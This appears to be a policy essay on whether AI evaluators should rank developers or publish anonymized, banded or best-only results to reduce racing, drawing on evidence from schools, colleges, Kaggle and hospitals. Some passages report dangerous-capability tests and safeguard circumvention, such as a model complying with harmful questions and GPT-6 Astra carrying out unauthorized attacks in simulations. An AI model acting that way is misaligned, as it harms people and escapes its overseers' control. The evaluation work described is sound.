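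Publication probably still informs mostly outsiders when a model has been released, because rivals can test it themselves. This is probably not true of unreleased models, which matter more for developers' commitments about being in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing its loss data "at a real cost to itself," and Kaplan notes that developers rarely share such figures. Publishing such data gives competitors information they couldn't have measured themselves.

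Christiano's argument that faster progress now is offset by slower progress later has weakened most. He made it when developers had invested little in agents and many easy improvements remained. Agents are now a main product of the leading developers. He also valued later days more highly because AI would be more powerful by then, and by that reasoning losing a day in 2026 is worse than losing one in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

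Christiano's estimate of the harms covered extra investment and better-informed research, but not developers cutting precautions because a published result showed a rival ahead of them. OpenAI's code red is not known to have led it to cut precautions. If such cuts are common, though, the ratio of benefits to harms is lower than Christiano thought, mostly because of the parts of a report that compare developers.

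## Publishing results without a ranking

An evaluator can publish results without ranking developers by removing some or all of the comparison between them. The smallest change is to list the systems alphabetically and keep every name and score in the table. The evaluator can also drop the composite index and give only a score for each test. Or it can publish no comparative table, and instead report on each system separately or send the results only to the people who need them.

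Suppose the institute in the example adds two more tests of cyber skills:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | 62 | 60 | 41 |
| Breaking into networks | 48 | 55 | 39 |
| Finding software flaws | 70 | 66 | 72 |
| *Average, equal weights* | 60.0 | 60.3 | 50.7 |
| *Average, first test counted twice* | 60.5 | 60.3 | 48.3 |

Deleting the two averages makes more difference than listing the systems alphabetically, which hides nothing here. A, B and C each lead one test, so none leads overall until someone chooses weights. B comes first if the tests are weighted equally, and A does if attacks count twice. The institute could also drop the comparative table and issue three separate reports, each stating which skills one system has and whether it has passed 50. A journalist could still compare the systems, but would have to assemble the comparison from the reports.

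### College applicants and the alphabetical list

For years, *U.S. News* numbered only the undergraduate colleges near the top of its ranking and listed others alphabetically. It also published data on those colleges' quality and the method it used to calculate ranks. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) examines whether applicants respond to the information in a ranking or only to the printed rank.

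Good colleges tend both to rank high and to attract many applicants, so a simple comparison can't show how the ranking affects applications. *Perceptions of Institutional Quality* (Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, 2017) explains that Luca and Smith used changes in the *U.S. News* formula, which can change a college's rank when nothing about the college has changed. *U.S. News* changed its method six times in the 1990s. One change moved the California Institute of Technology from ninth in 1998 to first in 1999, an example from Luca and Smith that Friedman quotes in *Rethinking National University Rankings*.

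Where the magazine printed ranks, moving up one place raised a college's applications by about 1 percentage point, so a rise of eight places like Caltech's would bring about 8% more applications. Where the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, rank had no effect on applications. Readers had the data and the method to work out the ranks themselves, but apparently very few did, even though choosing a college is one of the biggest purchases a family makes.

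The colleges listed alphabetically ranked lower than the numbered ones, and their applicants may have cared less about rank. But Meyer and colleagues found a layout effect that these differences can't explain. They studied national universities and liberal arts colleges from 2004 to 2013, when *U.S. News* numbered more than 100 in each group. The first page of the printed list always ended at or just before 50th place. Applications dropped by 2% to 6% when a college fell below 50th place, although the magazine's quality score showed no matching drop. The effect was stronger in the earlier years, when the printed guide mattered more. Part of the effect may come from 50 being a round number, since they also found weaker evidence of a similar drop at 100.

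These findings support removing ranks, but they don't show that alphabetical order is enough. Readers who wanted to rank the alphabetically listed colleges had to combine several measures using the magazine's weights, so Luca and Smith tested a neutral order and a missing total together. Readers can rank three AI developers with one score each at a glance, so alphabetical order will probably do very little when an evaluator has one headline test and a handful of systems. It should do more when an evaluator publishes 20 test results for each of 30 systems and no total.

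Luca and Smith also measured the behavior of applicants, who correspond to an AI developer's customers. A rival developer, however, will calculate its own rank from the published results, so leaving out the ranks could reduce racing only by lowering enmity.

### When Wales stopped publishing school tables

From 1992 the British government published exam results for every secondary school in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into league tables. In July 2001 the new Welsh government went further than *U.S. News* and announced that it would stop publishing the results. England continued, and the two school systems otherwise remained very similar, so researchers could use English schools to estimate what would have happened in Wales if publication had continued.

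Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, paired Welsh schools with English ones that had similar exam results, poverty rates and funding. They then compared results at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at 16, from 2000 and 2001 with those from 2004 to 2008, allowing for how well each year's pupils had done at 14.

Results in Wales fell by 1.92 grades per pupil per year relative to England, roughly the difference between a B and a D in one subject. The share of pupils with at least five good passes, which newspapers ranked schools by, fell by 3.4 percentage points. Average grades, which mattered less in the league tables, fell by a similar amount relative to their usual variation. If schools had previously been gaming the published measure, it should have fallen much further than average grades. The fall therefore looks like a real loss of effort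 or attention.

Grades fell most in the weakest schools. The University of Bristol's *Naming and shaming schools works* reports a fall of three grades per pupil in the poorest quarter of Welsh schools and no effect in the top quarter of the league tables.

Only Wales changed its policy, so anything else that happened there but not in England could account for part of the result. Burgess and colleagues considered several other explanations, including new vocational qualifications that England introduced in 2005 and Wales in 2007. These made up too few of the exam points to explain the whole effect, though they may have distorted its timing. The estimated loss peaked at 3.88 grades in 2006 and fell to 2.03 by 2008.

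*Abolishing school league tables in Wales* (Burgess, 2011) suggests two reasons for the fall. Without tables, parents found it harder to avoid weak schools, and weak schools no longer faced public shame. The loss of public shame may have mattered more. If parents' choices were the main reason, the effect should have been larger where many schools competed for the same pupils, but Burgess and colleagues found no such pattern.

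Welsh local governments still collected the results and discussed them with schools, so losing the public comparison was enough on its own to change what schools did. This suggests that an AI evaluator could keep measuring and keep the government informed while still taking some pressure off developers, which is encouraging for anyone worried about racing. Less pressure was a loss in Wales, where everyone wanted pupils to learn more, but an evaluator would want hazardous AI skills to improve more slowly.

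The Welsh study provides little evidence about how the leading AI developers, who are the most likely to build something dangerous, would respond to the end of leaderboards. The top quarter of schools didn't react, which, taken literally, suggests that ending leaderboards would ease the pressure on developers in tenth place but not on the first three. But good schools in Cardiff and Swansea weren't competing for first place in Wales. Most pupils go to a school near home, and a popular school fills its places whether it comes 5th or 15th. AI developers sell to the same customers all over the world, and the leaders pass one another every few weeks.

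### Leaderboards in prediction contests

Kaggle's contests look more like the AI race. Kaggle is a website where companies offer prizes for the most accurate predictions of things like insurance claims or hotel bookings. A public leaderboard shows every team's scores as they come in. In *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2020), Lemus and Marshall studied 57 of these contests, which had an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000 on average.

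All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall built a model to estimate what would have happened without one. In the model, a player compares the cost of another try with the improved chance of winning after each attempt. They estimated players' costs and abilities from the real contests, then simulated the same contests with players who saw only their own scores.

The leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%. Stronger players accounted for most of the extra submissions. A strong player who can't see the other scores may stop after a good result, not knowing that someone else has done better. Weaker players seem to have submitted less when they could see how far behind they were, though the estimate is too imprecise to be certain. In about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowered the best score, probably because it discouraged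 too many players.

It raised submissions most where each attempt was expensive relative to the prize and where strong players' scores varied so much that the lead changed often. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, where training runs are very expensive and leads are short. By the study's estimates, players in most contests together spent more on their attempts than the prize was worth.

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that didn't depend on their model. They divided 220 students into 44 contests of five people, with a $50 gift card as the prize, and showed a leaderboard in a randomly chosen half. The contests without a leaderboard had 31.6 fewer submissions on average. The average across all 44 was 23.6, which implies about 39 submissions with a leaderboard and 8 without. The best score was also lower without a leaderboard, by about 30% of the overall average.

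This gap is far larger than the 21% from the real contests. One likely reason is that players without a leaderboard got no feedback in the experiment, apparently not even their own scores, and it's hard to keep improving an answer without knowing how good it is. AI developers always know their own scores, so the 21% is the better guide.

*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examined 755 software contests and found that most contestants did worse when more rivals entered, while the most skilled did better. The study concerns the number of competitors rather than what they can see, but it fits the Kaggle result and not the Welsh one. Pressure motivates the people who might win when only the top places are rewarded, and the worst performers when they are the ones punished, as in Wales. Most of the money in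 AI goes to developers at or near the front, so the contests are probably the better comparison, and hiding the standings might well slow the leaders.

The Kaggle contests show something close to the largest effect that hiding a leaderboard could have. Only the organizer can score a Kaggle submission, so players don't know where they stand when the leaderboard is hidden, whereas an AI developer can test a rival's model the day it is released. The contests also measured attempts and accuracy, and they can't show whether hiding a leaderboard affects safety, because the players had no safety precautions to cut.

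### The World Bank's unranked report

The World Bank has tried dropping the overall score. In September 2021 it ended *Doing Business*, a ranking that many governments had worked to climb, after data irregularities and possible ethical breaches damaged trust in it. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, scores each economy on ten topics, such as taxation and international trade, and on three "pillars": regulations, public services, and how efficiently the two work in practice.

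In its *Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023), the World Bank promised to address "unhealthy" competition by avoiding "excessive hype around economy rankings." Reports would stress a country's own progress over time and its distance from the best performance. The Bank hadn't yet decided whether to calculate an overall score, but the first edition, published in October 2024, had none. Norman Loayza, the director responsible, told a trade magazine that the Bank wanted to avoid rankings that encourage a race to the bottom, in which governments deregulate to cut costs for some businesses and leave society worse off. This resembles the worry that competing AI developers will cut back on precautions.

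The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) leaves out a total score, but it prints scores for 101 economies to two decimal places and names the leader in each pillar. Czechia came first for regulations with 80.73, South Korea for public services with 80.22, and Singapore for efficiency with 79.25. The report also divides economies into fifths and names the eight that were in the top fifth on all three pillars. Governments can still use many of these results to boast, and a critic in Asia Times called the result only a more fragmented ranking system.

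Governments still compared their results with those of other economies. On the day the first edition appeared, the Hong Kong government announced that Hong Kong was among the top ten of the 50 economies covered, and fifth for efficiency. The newspaper headline was *Hong Kong ranks highly among world's top business-ready economies* (Wong and Ng). When the second edition came out, *HKSAR Government responds to World Bank Group Business Ready 2025 Report* placed Hong Kong in the top 20 in one pillar and in the second quintile in the other two.

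None of this shows whether governments now try less hard to win. The Bank has published only two partial editions, with a full one covering 164 economies due by the end of 2026. Besides leaving out the total, the Bank changed the scoring, and *Business Ready* gives points for rules that protect workers, consumers and the environment as well as for rules that make life easier for companies. If governments do stop cutting useful regulations, the new scoring may be a bigger reason than the missing rank.

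### AI benchmarks without an overall winner

The longest-running example in AI is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Chipmakers follow it closely. It has separate results for tasks such as recognizing images and translating text, but no summary score. Its designers gave two reasons for this. A summary score needs weights, and no weights suit everyone, since a company that only processes images doesn't care about translation. Many companies also submit results for only some tasks, which would make summary scores hard to compare.

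Even on a single task, different systems can win on different measures. In an example from an MLPerf presentation, one system finishes a task in 10 minutes with one chip and another finishes in 8 minutes with four. A list sorted by time puts the four-chip system first, although it used more than three times as much chip time. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, publishes results on its *MLPerf Inference* page in an interactive table that readers can filter. A buyer can find the fastest four-chip system for translation, for example, but the table has no overall first place that a developer could lose.

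MLCommons also restricts how others use MLPerf results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results to point out differences in things like the benchmark version or the number of chips, and forbid comparing MLPerf results with results from outside MLPerf. An AI evaluator could attach similar conditions to its scores. Such rules can restrain companies that want to use the benchmark's name in advertising, but they would probably do less to stop a journalist or an anonymous website.

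Hugging Face went further and in March 2025 closed its Open LLM Leaderboard, which had ranked more than 13,000 openly available models by their average score on a fixed set of tests. The company explained that the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and that the ranking could push people to improve in directions that no longer mattered. This is a worry about benchmark gaming, not racing. We can learn almost nothing from the closure about how leading developers would behave without a ranking, because most of the leaderboard's users were not frontier developers, and Chatbot Arena and the commercial indexes continued to publish rankings.

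### How others rebuild a ranking

Leaving out a ranking doesn't stop others from making one. Loayza gave the explanation about unhealthy competition to *Site Selection*, a magazine for companies deciding where to locate. The magazine's article, *New World Bank ‘Business Ready’ Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*, quotes the explanation and then prints a top ten, which the magazine made by averaging each economy's three pillar scores. Singapore came first, Estonia second and Hong Kong ninth.

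The World Bank had made this easy by releasing about 1,200 indicators for each economy and the tools to reproduce its results, partly to restore the trust that *Doing Business* had lost. An AI evaluator faces the same conflict. Researchers need detailed results to check its work, but a commercial site can use the same details to calculate an index within minutes. The site doesn't have to use sensible weights. In the table of three cyber tests, its choice of weights would decide whether A or B led, and either lead would be far smaller than the errors in the scores.

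*U.S. News* kept ranking all the law schools that withdrew from its ranking. In late 2022 Yale's law school announced that it would no longer supply data. Harvard's followed the same day, and dozens of others joined them later. The magazine rebuilt its formula around figures that schools must report to the American Bar Association, gave its opinion surveys less weight, and the next year ranked Yale and Stanford joint first. A developer that withdrew from an AI leaderboard would find it even harder to avoid being ranked, because anyone with an account can test its released models.

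Developers also make rankings themselves. A typical launch announcement includes a chart comparing the new model with its rivals on tests the developer picked. Evidence from schools suggests what to expect when comparison is left to those being compared. After Wales stopped its tables, 12 of 17 secondary schools in Cardiff still published their headline exam result, and the five that didn't had worse results than the local average. *Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2014) found that most business schools that displayed a ranking on their websites made it vaguer in a way that flattered them. For example, a school in 18th place might call itself "top 20." The best schools were the least likely to display their rankings.

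So an official table has the advantage of limiting what developers can claim. If the institute publishes nothing comparable, A can advertise a 12-point lead on a test of its own choosing, and buyers have no neutral figure to compare it with. B may then feel more pressure than it would have from the 2-point lead in the institute's table.

### When one evaluator's restraint matters

The Welsh tables are an exception because nobody rebuilt them. Results for individual schools stayed on a government website, but Burgess and colleagues searched for private sites that compared Welsh schools and found none. Collecting the figures for every school in the country apparently took more work than it was worth. The scores of ten AI developers are easy to collect, though, and commercial sites already attract attention by compiling them.

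An evaluator that drops its ranking removes less of the reward for leading if other rankings exist. Suppose a fifth of what B loses when A is ahead depends on the institute's table, and commercial sites' rankings restore half of that. Dropping the table then removes a tenth of B's loss. If enmity in the simplest race model falls in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.45, a leader with a gap of 0.1 raises its safety from 0.20 to 0.22. If instead published rankings account for half of B's loss, and all evaluators drop them together and nobody rebuilds them, enmity falls to 0.25 and the leader's safety doubles to 0.40. These shares are invented, but an evaluator that acts alone while many others publish rankings can't expect to have much effect.

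Leaving out a ranking could even make things worse, because readers who lose a careful ranking may turn to a careless one that has no error bars and changes every week. A public institute that publishes a comparison can say when two models are too close to separate, and journalists may repeat that.

An evaluator has more influence over results that nobody else can produce, such as those from secret tests or unreleased models. If a government institute dropped its table of general coding or mathematics scores, hardly anyone would notice. The institute's test of writing attacks is therefore one of the better places to try leaving out the ranking. But listing the systems alphabetically wouldn't hide the ranking, because there are only three of them, with one score each. The institute would have to withhold either the developers' names or the exact scores to keep A's 2-point lead out of the news.

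## Hiding developers' names and reporting only the best result

The idea of publishing only the best result came up in August 2023 in a forum discussion of Paul Christiano's argument for sharing capability results. ARC Evals, the testing team that later became the non-profit METR, had just published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The team built four simple agents by giving language models tools to act with, then tested them on 12 tasks related to gathering resources, copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the team warned that the next generation might do much better.

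One commenter agreed with Christiano that the public should know what AI systems can do, but worried that developers would compete for the best result on this test. The commenter wasn't sure this would be bad but, in case it was, proposed publishing only the best performance on each task across all the models. A member of the ARC Evals team replied that the report already listed only the number of agents that completed each task, and asked whether that dealt with the problem. The team member didn't say that the team had chosen this format to discourage competition.

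Reporting how many agents completed each task gives more information than reporting only whether any agent did. Suppose all four agents complete the same two of the 12 tasks, two agents complete a third, one agent completes a fourth, one agent, possibly the same one, completes a fifth, and nobody completes the rest. A best-result report would show that at least one agent completed each of five tasks. The counts add up to 12 completions, so they also show that the agents completed three tasks on average and that the best one completed between three and five. Neither format shows which agent was best.

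### When the best results come from different systems

Reporting only the best result on each task can produce a total higher than any single system's score. In the running example, A passes 62 of the 100 tasks and B passes 60. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, both pass about 49 of the same tasks, so at least one of them passes about 62 + 60 − 49 = 73. The report would show 73 passes, or more if C passed any of the others, although no system passed more than 62. This could mislead a government that acts when a score reaches 50, because two systems that each scored 45, with the same correlation, would together pass about 57 tasks.

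The same thing can happen with one model tested twice. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles unconnected with ARC Evals, and 188 in another. It passed only 146 tasks in both runs, so counting the better attempt at each task would give 227 passes, 22% more than the average run. The overlap between runs (*J*, the number of tasks passed in both divided by the number passed in at least one) ranged from 0.49 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model passes the same number of tasks in each run, counting the better attempts multiplies that number by 2/(1+*J*), which would add about 34% for Kimi and 12% for Gemini.

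Whether this matters depends on the danger. A criminal who can use all three systems may try A first and switch to B when A fails, so the 73 tasks are a fair measure of what the criminal can do. But an agent that copies itself without human help must have all the necessary skills itself. If A can only obtain computing power and B can only install a copy, the best results on the two tasks would suggest a danger that neither system poses alone. The institute can avoid this by publishing the highest overall score of any single system, which here is 62.

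Even the best score tends to rise as an evaluator tests more systems, because the top score is partly luck. A chart of the best score so far can never fall, and with 30 equally able systems and a typical error of 3 points, it could climb by about 6 points without any progress. Luck on this scale can't explain the changes in UK AISI's trends report, though. The best models it tested almost never completed software tasks of an hour or more in late 2023, but succeeded over 40% of the time by mid-2025.

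### The UK institute's changing formats

UK AISI first published test results in May 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. It tested five models from major developers and called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, using the same color for each model throughout. The models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, tried to solve computer security puzzles and worked as agents on software tasks. The institute also tested the safeguards of four of them. Green complied with up to 28% of the harmful questions in the institute's private set when the institute made no attempt to get around its safeguards.

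The institute sent each developer detailed findings about its own model. It gave no reason for withholding the names from everyone else.

The trends report of December 2025, which said it did not compare developers, went further by mostly combining the results from tests of more than 30 systems. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explained that the institute had until then shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies, but that AI was advancing so fast that the public needed to see them too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gave transparency, public understanding and responsible debate as the reasons for publishing, and neither document mentions racing.

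There is no evidence that the institute withheld names to reduce racing. It may have done so because its work with Anthropic and OpenAI was voluntary, and a developer may be more willing to hand over a model if a bad result won't appear under its name.

The institute has gone back and forth between hiding developers' names and printing them. According to UK AISI's blog, it published reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, months after the color-coded results and a year before the trends report. In 2026 it published named reports on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, among others.

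Reporting on one model at a time can still reveal how developers rank. The institute described GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and as the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. A reader could easily work out which developer had got there first. The September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra instead compared the model with OpenAI's earlier ones, and found that it carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often. This comparison shows the public whether OpenAI's models are getting worse in this respect without ranking them against rivals' models.

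International tests haven't consistently hidden names either. The British and American institutes jointly tested both models named in the 2024 reports, and they named Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026. An international exercise in July 2025 was meant to improve methods for testing agents, including tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Evaluators can learn whether a testing method works without comparing developers, so an exercise like that could leave out names without losing much.

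The same is true of much of what the public needs to know. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, argues that numerical comparisons between language models go out of date very quickly, while findings about what the models can and can't do as a group stay useful for longer. Reiter mainly means descriptive findings, such as how models fail. A single best score also goes out of date, but a series of best scores shows how fast a danger is growing. UK AISI reported that models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. A minister preparing for attacks can use those figures without knowing who built the models.

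### What each developer can still work out

If a report gives only the best result and omits developers' names, buyers and investors learn less from it than developers do, because a developer that knows its own score can compare it with the published one.

| Reader | Anonymized scores: 60, 41, 62 | Best score only: 62 |
|---|---|---|
| A, knowing it scored 62 | It leads by 2 points | It leads, by an unknown margin |
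| B, knowing it scored 60 | It trails by 2 points and leads the third system by 19 | It trails the leader by 2 points |
| C, knowing it scored 41 | It trails by 21 and 19 points | It trails the leader by 21 points |
| Buyer or investor | Two unnamed systems are close together, and one is well behind | Some system scored 62 |

B still learns of the 2-point gap under either format, so neither will reduce racing much unless B is hurrying mainly because customers and investors can see that A is ahead.

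When only the best score is reported, A can no longer tell a 2-point lead from a 20-point one. It might hurry because it fears a rival is close, or relax because it assumes nobody is. The race models don't cover a case where the followers know the gap and the leader doesn't, so they can't show whether hiding the gap from the leader would make the race safer.

The institute could keep B from calculating the gap by not telling B its score. It could tell B only that B's system had passed 50 and describe the attacks that worked, so that B could prepare safeguards. This would work only if B couldn't estimate its score well from its own tests. It would also make the institute's findings harder for B to check or challenge.

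A can also undo the anonymity by announcing that its system scored 62. In an anonymized report, the remaining scores, 60 and 41, must then belong to B and C. A buyer who couldn't tell which was B's would expect B's score to be 50.5, the average of the two, so B would gain by announcing its 60, and everyone would then know that C scored 41. In a best-result report, A's announcement reveals who came first but not the other scores. The institute could require developers to keep their results confidential in return for detailed feedback. MLCommons' rules on advertising MLPerf results are a precedent for restricting what companies do with a score, but a developer might not agree to keep a good result confidential.

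### How outsiders can identify a system

People began guessing which models the institute had tested as soon as the color-coded results appeared. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* quoted the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who didn't think the tests had included OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra, which the companies had presented only the week before. Her guess didn't match colors to models, but ruling out models narrows the possible matches for each color.

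Readers can also use dates to identify a system on a chart of the best score so far. If the line rises in a month when only one leading developer released a model, they will know whose model raised it. The institute could mark progress by quarter or half-year instead. Unreleased models need more care, because rivals would learn from a rise before any public release that someone has a stronger system in private. Waiting until the release to update the chart would prevent this but delay a public warning.

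Public benchmark scores offer another way to match labels to names. Suppose an analyst uses them to predict that A will score 63 on the institute's test of writing attacks, B 58 and C 42, and that such predictions are typically off by 5 points. The institute then publishes unnamed scores of 60, 41 and 62. The 41 almost certainly belongs to C. If the analyst has no other reason to match 62 with A or with B, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, then

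log odds that 62 belongs to A = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) / *σ*²,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two published scores, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the predictions and *σ* is the typical error. Here that is (62 − 60)(63 − 58)/25 = 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%. The analyst has identified C but has learned little about which developer leads.

The analyst can identify the developers much more reliably when several tests are published under the same labels. Suppose the analyst predicts scores of 47 for A and 55 for B on breaking into networks, and 71 and 67 on finding software flaws. The institute publishes 48 and 70 for the system that scored 62, and 55 and 66 for the one that scored 60. These tests add 2.24 and 0.64 to the log odds that the system that scored 62 is A's, which brings the total to 3.28 and the probability to 96%. The analyst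 can now say with some confidence that A had the higher score for writing attacks, which that test alone could hardly have shown.

The institute could prevent this by changing the labels from one test to the next. On the network test, where the gap is 7 points, the analyst could still match A and B with about 90% confidence, but the probability for writing attacks would go back to 60%. Anonymity therefore hides who is ahead better when the lead is narrow, which is useful if narrow leads drive racing more than wide ones do. However, changing the labels would also prevent readers from seeing whether one system combined several dangerous skills.

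Outsiders could have tried to match UK AISI's 2024 results to known models in this way. Each color stood for the same model in every test, and the models had distinct patterns of results. For example, Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short agent tasks, while Green completed less than 10%. The institute had also used 95 public security puzzles and released its testing software, so an outsider could have run candidate models on the same puzzles and compared the percentages. To match the results exactly, they would also have needed the same tools and settings.

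Results for individual tasks would make a system even easier to recognize. AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI* page provides responses from 80 systems to 526 puzzles. If an evaluator published unnamed results on those puzzles, readers could compare them with the named ones. GPT-5.4 passed noticeably different tasks in its two runs, so matches would be inexact, but a comparison over hundreds of tasks can work despite a lot of noise. An evaluator that wants to keep names hidden should therefore publish few results per system and keep its tasks secret.

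### Public and private feedback

If an evaluator hides the names but tells each developer its own results, the developer has the information it needs to fix a problem but faces less public pressure to do so. Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler tested fairly directly how much such pressure matters to hospitals in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003). They compared Wisconsin hospitals named in a public report with others that received their results privately and others that received no report.

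The hospitals in the public report did more to improve, especially in areas where they had scored badly. In a 2005 follow-up, the researchers found that public reporting had improved results in the kinds of care it covered. The hospitals had not gained or lost much market share, but the report had affected their reputations. Hospital managers apparently cared about a bad public result even when few patients went elsewhere.

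The public report covered the hospitals in one part of Wisconsin, while the other hospitals were randomly assigned to get a private report or none. Differences between that area and the rest of the state could explain some of the public report's effect. The finding does fit what happened in Wales, where exam results got worse after the public tables ended, even though local governments kept discussing results with schools.

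This evidence supports hiding developers' names for some AI results and naming them for others. A hospital that responds to a bad score by improving its care helps its patients, but a developer that responds by improving a hazardous skill, such as writing cyberattacks, could put people at risk. The weaker response to private feedback is therefore an advantage for hazardous skills. But if the low score is for blocking harmful requests, the public wants a strong response, and hiding the developer's name removes some of the reason for one.

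### Weaknesses with no named owner

UK AISI's trends report compares how long an expert needed to find a way around the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. One took about 40 times as much effort as the other. The report calls them Model A and Model B (no relation to the developers in the running example), so a hospital or university choosing an AI system couldn't use the result to avoid the one with weaker safeguards, and a journalist couldn't ask its developer what had gone wrong.

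Anonymity also spreads blame among developers. If one of five unnamed models has a serious weakness and readers have no other clues, they suspect each developer equally. The careless developer avoids most of the damage to its reputation, and the other four undeservedly share the rest. A developer that spends money on better safeguards also gets little credit for them.

A government that knows the developers' names can still act on the results, and UK AISI says its findings inform its work with AI companies. But voters have to trust that the government is using what it knows. If a system's safeguards stayed weak for a year, the public couldn't tell whether officials had pressed the developer, been refused, or done nothing. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 forum post, similarly argues that when a developer publishes the results of its own tests, outsiders can hold it to account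 for how it interprets them and what it does next.

Readers also find a result harder to judge when they know too little about how the evaluator got it. In August 2023 the newsletter *AI 23 fundamental problems with RLHF* raised the concern that the ARC Evals team had built basic agents, watched them fail and reported the failure, when a little more work might have fixed some of the problems. The report gave too few details for outsiders to know how hard the team had tried. Naming the models wouldn't have answered this objection to the team's methods, but hiding names makes results even harder to judge, because outsiders can't rerun a test on an unidentified model.

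In METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, the ARC Evals team explained that it kept some of its methods private because publishing them in full could make harmful capabilities easier to build. For such cases, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that a developer could share its tests privately with other developers, governments and outside evaluators, then publish a small, partly random sample of tasks with records of what the model did. Choosing some tasks at random makes it harder for the developer to publish only those that make its work look good. An institute that withholds names could do the same with its own tests, as long as the published records don't identify the models.

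Naming the developer of a system with a weakness also has a drawback, because criminals learn which system to attack. Software security researchers commonly handle this by reporting a flaw privately, giving the company a fixed time to repair it, and then publishing. UK AISI worked with the National Cyber Security Centre in 2025 on adapting this practice to AI safeguards. An evaluator could apply it to names by first publishing a weakness without the developer's name, then adding the name once the deadline has passed. The developer would know from the start that it would be named, so it would have a reason to fix the problem quickly. The evaluator could leave A's 2-point lead in writing attacks out of the report altogether.

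## Replacing exact scores with bands, grades and thresholds

An evaluator can name every developer and still hide small gaps by reporting scores less precisely. It can round them, so that scores of 62 and 60 both appear as 60. It can sort them into bands or letter grades, or report only which systems reached a pass mark. It can also leave the scores exact but give two systems the same rank when the test can't reliably distinguish them.

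Which gaps readers see depends on where the band edges fall. Rounding to the nearest ten hides the gap between 62 and 60, but it turns scores of 66 and 64 into 70 and 60. If the edges fall at random relative to the scores, ten-point bands hide a 2-point gap four times out of five and show it as a full band the rest of the time. Measurement error can also put two equally able systems in different bands. If each score has an error of 3 points, this would happen about a third of the time with ten-point bands and about one time in seven with 25-point bands.

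### What one more point is worth

Economists have a standard model of how rewards for rank affect effort, set out in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). The paper treats a company president's salary as a prize that gives everyone lower down a reason to work. This would explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of a promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not.

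In the model, two equally able contestants each decide how much to invest in skill. A contestant's output is its skill plus luck. The one with the higher output gets a prize *W*₁ and the other gets *W*₂. Each keeps investing until another unit of skill costs as much as it brings in:

marginal cost = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0)

Here *g*(0) is the rate at which a contestant's chance of winning rises with skill when the contestants are evenly matched. If each contestant's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, then *g*(0) = 1/(2*s*√π).

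On the institute's test, the error *s* is 3 points, so one more point raises a developer's chance of beating an equal rival by about 9.4 percentage points. If first place is worth $10 million more than second, the extra point is worth $940,000. Doubling the error to 6 points would halve that value, because luck would decide more of the result. A more accurate test therefore increases the pressure on close rivals. Lazear and Rosen also note that effort in a contest settles at a steady level only if luck matters enough, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a leaderboard without luck may never settle.

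The value of an extra point is proportional to exp(−*d*²/4*s*²), where *d* is the gap between the rivals, so it falls as the gap widens. B is 2 points behind A, and one more point raises its chance of coming first by 8.4 percentage points. C is 21 points behind and would gain practically nothing from one more point.

Lazear and Rosen concluded that contests can produce the right amount of effort, because the employers in their model pay for output they want. But an evaluator worried about racing wants less of some kinds of effort. It can't easily change what customers and investors pay for a better result, but its choice of format affects how much one more point changes the published result.

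### Where bands put the pressure

According to Lazear and Rosen, trying to beat a fixed standard can motivate people just as much as trying to beat a rival. The edge of a band is a fixed standard. If the edge is at *E* and a developer's true ability is *m*, one more point raises its chance of reaching the higher band at a rate of *φ*((*E* − *m*)/*s*)/*s*, where *φ* is the standard normal density. With an edge at 75, this gives:

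| Developer's true ability | Gain per point, error of 3 | Gain per point, error of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.001 percentage points | 0.6 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 74 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| 75 | 13.3 | 6.6 |

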